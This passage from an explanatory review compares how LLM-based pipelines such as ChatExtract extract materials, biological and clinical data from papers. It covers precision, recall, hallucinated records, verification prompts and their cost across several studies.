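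A tool can do well on empty papers and still have poor precision on others. The clearest example is ChemDataExtractor, which extracted nothing from the five empty papers, so all 27 of its false records came from the 37 papers that reported band gaps. ChatExtract with Qwen could have had 90% precision on those 37 papers only if about 51 of its 56 false records came from the five empty ones.

A high Null-Precision is still useful to someone who plans to read the papers. With ChatExtract and Qwen, that person would open at most 42 of the 200 papers, 37 with data and five without. Ning and colleagues suggest that a Null-Precision above 90% may be enough for such exploratory work. They also suggest that a database too large to check by hand needs an F1 score above 90%, but the best F1 score in their test was 27%.

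### Why recall was so low

The best recall was 20%. Of the 220 band gaps, 82 appeared in tables, and 70 needed information from another sentence, such as the full name of a material later called "it". ChatExtract's passages contain only the title and two sentences, so they often lack this information. Even when a paper stated a material and its band gap once, in a single sentence, no tool recovered more than a quarter of the records. The tools had usually found these data but got a detail wrong, which the strict scoring counts against both precision and recall.

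The layout of a PDF may matter too. ChatExtract with Qwen had an F1 score of 27% on the published versions and 18% on the preprints, although the text was nearly the same. The estimated uncertainties were eight and six points, so part of this gap may be chance.

Choosing relevant chunks first, as LangChain does, can lose data in a different way. Ning and colleagues gave LangChain increasingly long excerpts from a paper around the words "ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)". Three variants found the value when given 331 sentences, missed it with 341 and 351, and found it again with 359. The extra text changed how the program divided the paper, and irrelevant chunks displaced the right one among the five it retrieved. Retrieving ten chunks recovered the value.

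### Why 43% and 90.8% are not comparable

The 43% precision with Qwen and the 90.8% with GPT-4 come from tests too different for the lower figure to count as a failed replication. Ning and colleagues used a much smaller model, a different property and whole PDFs, and they adapted the prompts to their own processing. Their scoring required the physical state of a material as well as its formula. Polak and Morgan also required identical values, but they worked with clean sentences and used prompts developed by trial and error on GPT models.

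The band-gap study also didn't run ChatExtract without follow-up questions, so it can't show how many false records the questions removed. LangChain is a poor substitute for that run because it selects and reads the text differently. The study does show that the complete method, used with modest models on ordinary papers, performs considerably worse than the bulk modulus test would lead a user to expect.

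### Critical cooling rates

Polak and Morgan's own larger test sits between the two. They ran ChatExtract on 684 papers about metallic glasses and compared the output with a manual extraction of every critical cooling rate. They scored three versions of the database:

| Version | Manual entries | ChatExtract entries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: everything extracted | 721 | 634 | 76.9% | 63.1% |
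| Cleaned: repeats within a paper removed | 637 | 553 | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Standardised: exact compositions and single values only | 313 | 286 | 91.9% | 84.2% |

Most of the errors that Polak and Morgan counted in the raw database involved ranges, limits or vaguely named materials. Standardisation removed most of these hard cases because it dropped every entry that lacked an exact composition or a single value.

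The percentages imply that standardising the cleaned database cut the number of false records from about 121 to about 23, but also removed about 169 correct records that were too vague to keep. The rise to 92% comes mainly from keeping only statements that are easier to extract, and would not help a user who needs the ranges and limits.

Polak and Morgan also had to standardise the entries with further prompts, text-processing programs and some manual correction, and they don't offer the procedure as a general method. They standardised the manual database separately, so an entry that remained in only one of the two databases still counted as an error. ChemDataExtractor2 had a precision of 49.2% and a recall of 35.1% on the same collection, so ChatExtract outperformed it here as well as in the bulk modulus test. As with the band gaps, Polak and Morgan did not run ChatExtract without follow-up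 questions.

### Leaving out uncertain records

Later projects have tried other safeguards. In *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* (2026), Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues built a database from 10,829 papers with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For tables, one prompt identified which properties were present and a second extracted their values, with an instruction to omit any entry the model was unsure of. No separate step verified the results.

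On about 1,800 records from 33 papers, precision was 98% and recall 80%. The pipeline missed 321 records, which the researchers attribute to the instruction to be cautious combined with unusual names for properties. They can't separate the two causes, so they don't know how much the instruction alone lowered recall. The instruction is an easy safeguard to add, since it takes one line in a prompt. But data is easier to extract from tables than from sentences, as Polak and Morgan also found.

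The errors differed from those on passages without data. Of the 32 hallucinated table records, 28 came from misread notation for an alloy's composition. In a separate test on paragraphs, all 49 hallucinations were wrong compositions, often because the model had to calculate the proportions of the elements. Five included elements that did not appear in the paper, often influenced by the worked examples that were in the prompt to prevent errors.

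In the full run of 22,397 tables, the pipeline returned no records for 8,396. Sundaram and colleagues did not measure how many of those 8,396 had no data to extract, or how many tables without such data yielded records.

### Questioning every item

In *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025) used an approach closer to ChatExtract's. They extracted nucleotide probes, short strands of DNA or RNA that detect a matching sequence. A Qwen model first listed every candidate in an article. For each candidate, the program then opened a new conversation, supplied the whole article again and asked a fixed series of narrow questions about the sequence's role and the experiment.

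A program then rejected records that broke the schema or contained characters that don't belong in a sequence, and it required at least 90% of each sequence to appear in the article. Of about 1,500 sequences, 210 passed the first checks and 208 passed all of them.

Simple rules then rejected nearly 1,300 sequences that had passed the model's questions. Many were probably damaged copies of real probes. Serdiukov and colleagues could often match a rejected string to a true sequence, and they estimate that this recovery step could raise the share of probes extracted to about 82%. Without it, the strict checks may greatly reduce recall. The paper doesn't report precision for the 208 remaining sequences or results without the questions for comparison.

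In a separate benchmark, letting a model reason longer reduced the share of probes it extracted correctly but did not measurably change its hallucination rate.

### Blank fields in systematic reviews

Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, tested GPT-4 on ten papers that modelled the spread of COVID-19. They ran the test in early 2024, so the results are for an older model. Over seven versions of the prompts, correct answers rose from 26 to 43 out of 60. The changes included telling GPT-4 to answer "unspecified" when a paper did not name its type of model, instead of inferring one. With the last version, GPT-4 got this item right for all ten papers.

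Three other items asked how each paper treated human behaviour, and allowed "no mention" as an answer. In the published results, the human reviewers judged "no mention" correct 19 times, and GPT-4 reported something anyway in eight of those cases, including all six for compliance with public health measures. Allowing GPT-4 to report nothing worked well for facts that a paper either states or doesn't, but poorly for matters of interpretation. The reviewers also found these items hard, and initially disagreed on 11 of the 30 answers.

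For clinical notes, the closest evidence is still the single-field comparison in *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning*. It reports only F1 scores, which don't show whether self-verification removed false values or recovered missing ones.

### Newer models

Stronger models find nearly all the expected data but still return many rows that nobody requested. In Romanov and colleagues' study of calcium binding, GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected rows and added 2.7 extra rows for each expected one. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 95.4% and added 1.9. If every extra row counts as false, precision was about 27% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Opus.

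That count is harsh, because the extra rows held real data from the papers and the reference table was one review's selection. A researcher would still have to sort through the extra rows, though. All 18 papers contained relevant data, so the test doesn't show how models handle papers with none. The study's separate task on brain organoids gives a little evidence on this, because one of its ten papers was a concept paper and only Opus 4.7 pointed this out without being asked.

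In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 Auto and Gemini 2.5 Flash each extract details from one machine-learning paper. They then gave each model the other two models' answers and let it revise its own. Correctness rose from 0.93 to 1.00 for ChatGPT and from 0.87 to 1.00 for Gemini, but fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for Claude. The study's conclusion nevertheless reports an improvement for all three.

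Gemini's compliance score, which covers hallucinations, unrequested information and departures from the required format, fell from 1.00 to 0.60. With a single paper, one or two changed answers could produce differences this large.

### What checking costs

Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, warn that methods like ChatExtract need more model calls, money and time for each value. They add that a more capable model often helps more than a better prompt or pipeline. The band-gap study's results partly support this. Replacing Llama2 13B with Qwen2.5 14B raised ChatExtract's precision from 7% to 43%, but Llama3.1 70B took almost four times as long as Qwen and found fewer correct records.

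With the same model, ChatExtract took at least 13 times as long as LangChain. It probably spent much of that time asking about every sentence, before any verification. Polak and Morgan's database of yield strengths (the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently) gives a rough idea of the proportions, with 10,269 raw records from 840,431 sentences. If dropping sentences without digits halves the collection, the relevance step takes about 420,000 questions. If the model also extracts 2.4 records for each one that survives the checks, as GPT-4 did for the bulk modulus, three follow-up questions per record add at most 74,000, or 18%.

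The balance changes when each question includes a whole article. In the probe study, asking about individual sequences was the slowest step and the main obstacle to using the process on a larger scale.

Cost rises in proportion to the number of runs, and the benefit depends on the model. In the calcium study, a majority vote over five runs raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from an average of 95.7% to 96.7%. It raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, whose runs varied much more, from 82.5% to 89.0%, but did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

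*PANINI-DR* (2026) compares the same system with and without verification and reports the cost, but its task is answering research questions. The system stores intermediate findings and, before reusing one, has a model review it and a program check its sources. The token counts are medians per question:

| Question set | Score with checks | Score without | Prompt tokens with checks | Prompt tokens without |
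|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 73.3% | 57.3% | 1,042,000 | 453,000 |
| FRAMES | 79.5% | 69.5% | 125,000 | 35,000 |
| MoNaCo | 0.583 (F1) | 0.517 (F1) | 288,000 | 47,000 |

Verification improved every score but used 2.3 to 6.1 times as many prompt tokens. A check may be more valuable in this system than for separate database records, because an early error can mislead later research.

None of these studies repeats Polak and Morgan's comparison on a current frontier model, using the same mostly data-free passages with and without the follow-up questions. The bulk modulus benchmark doesn't provide this comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, because the model was not run again with follow-up questions and the test may have left out the data-free passages.
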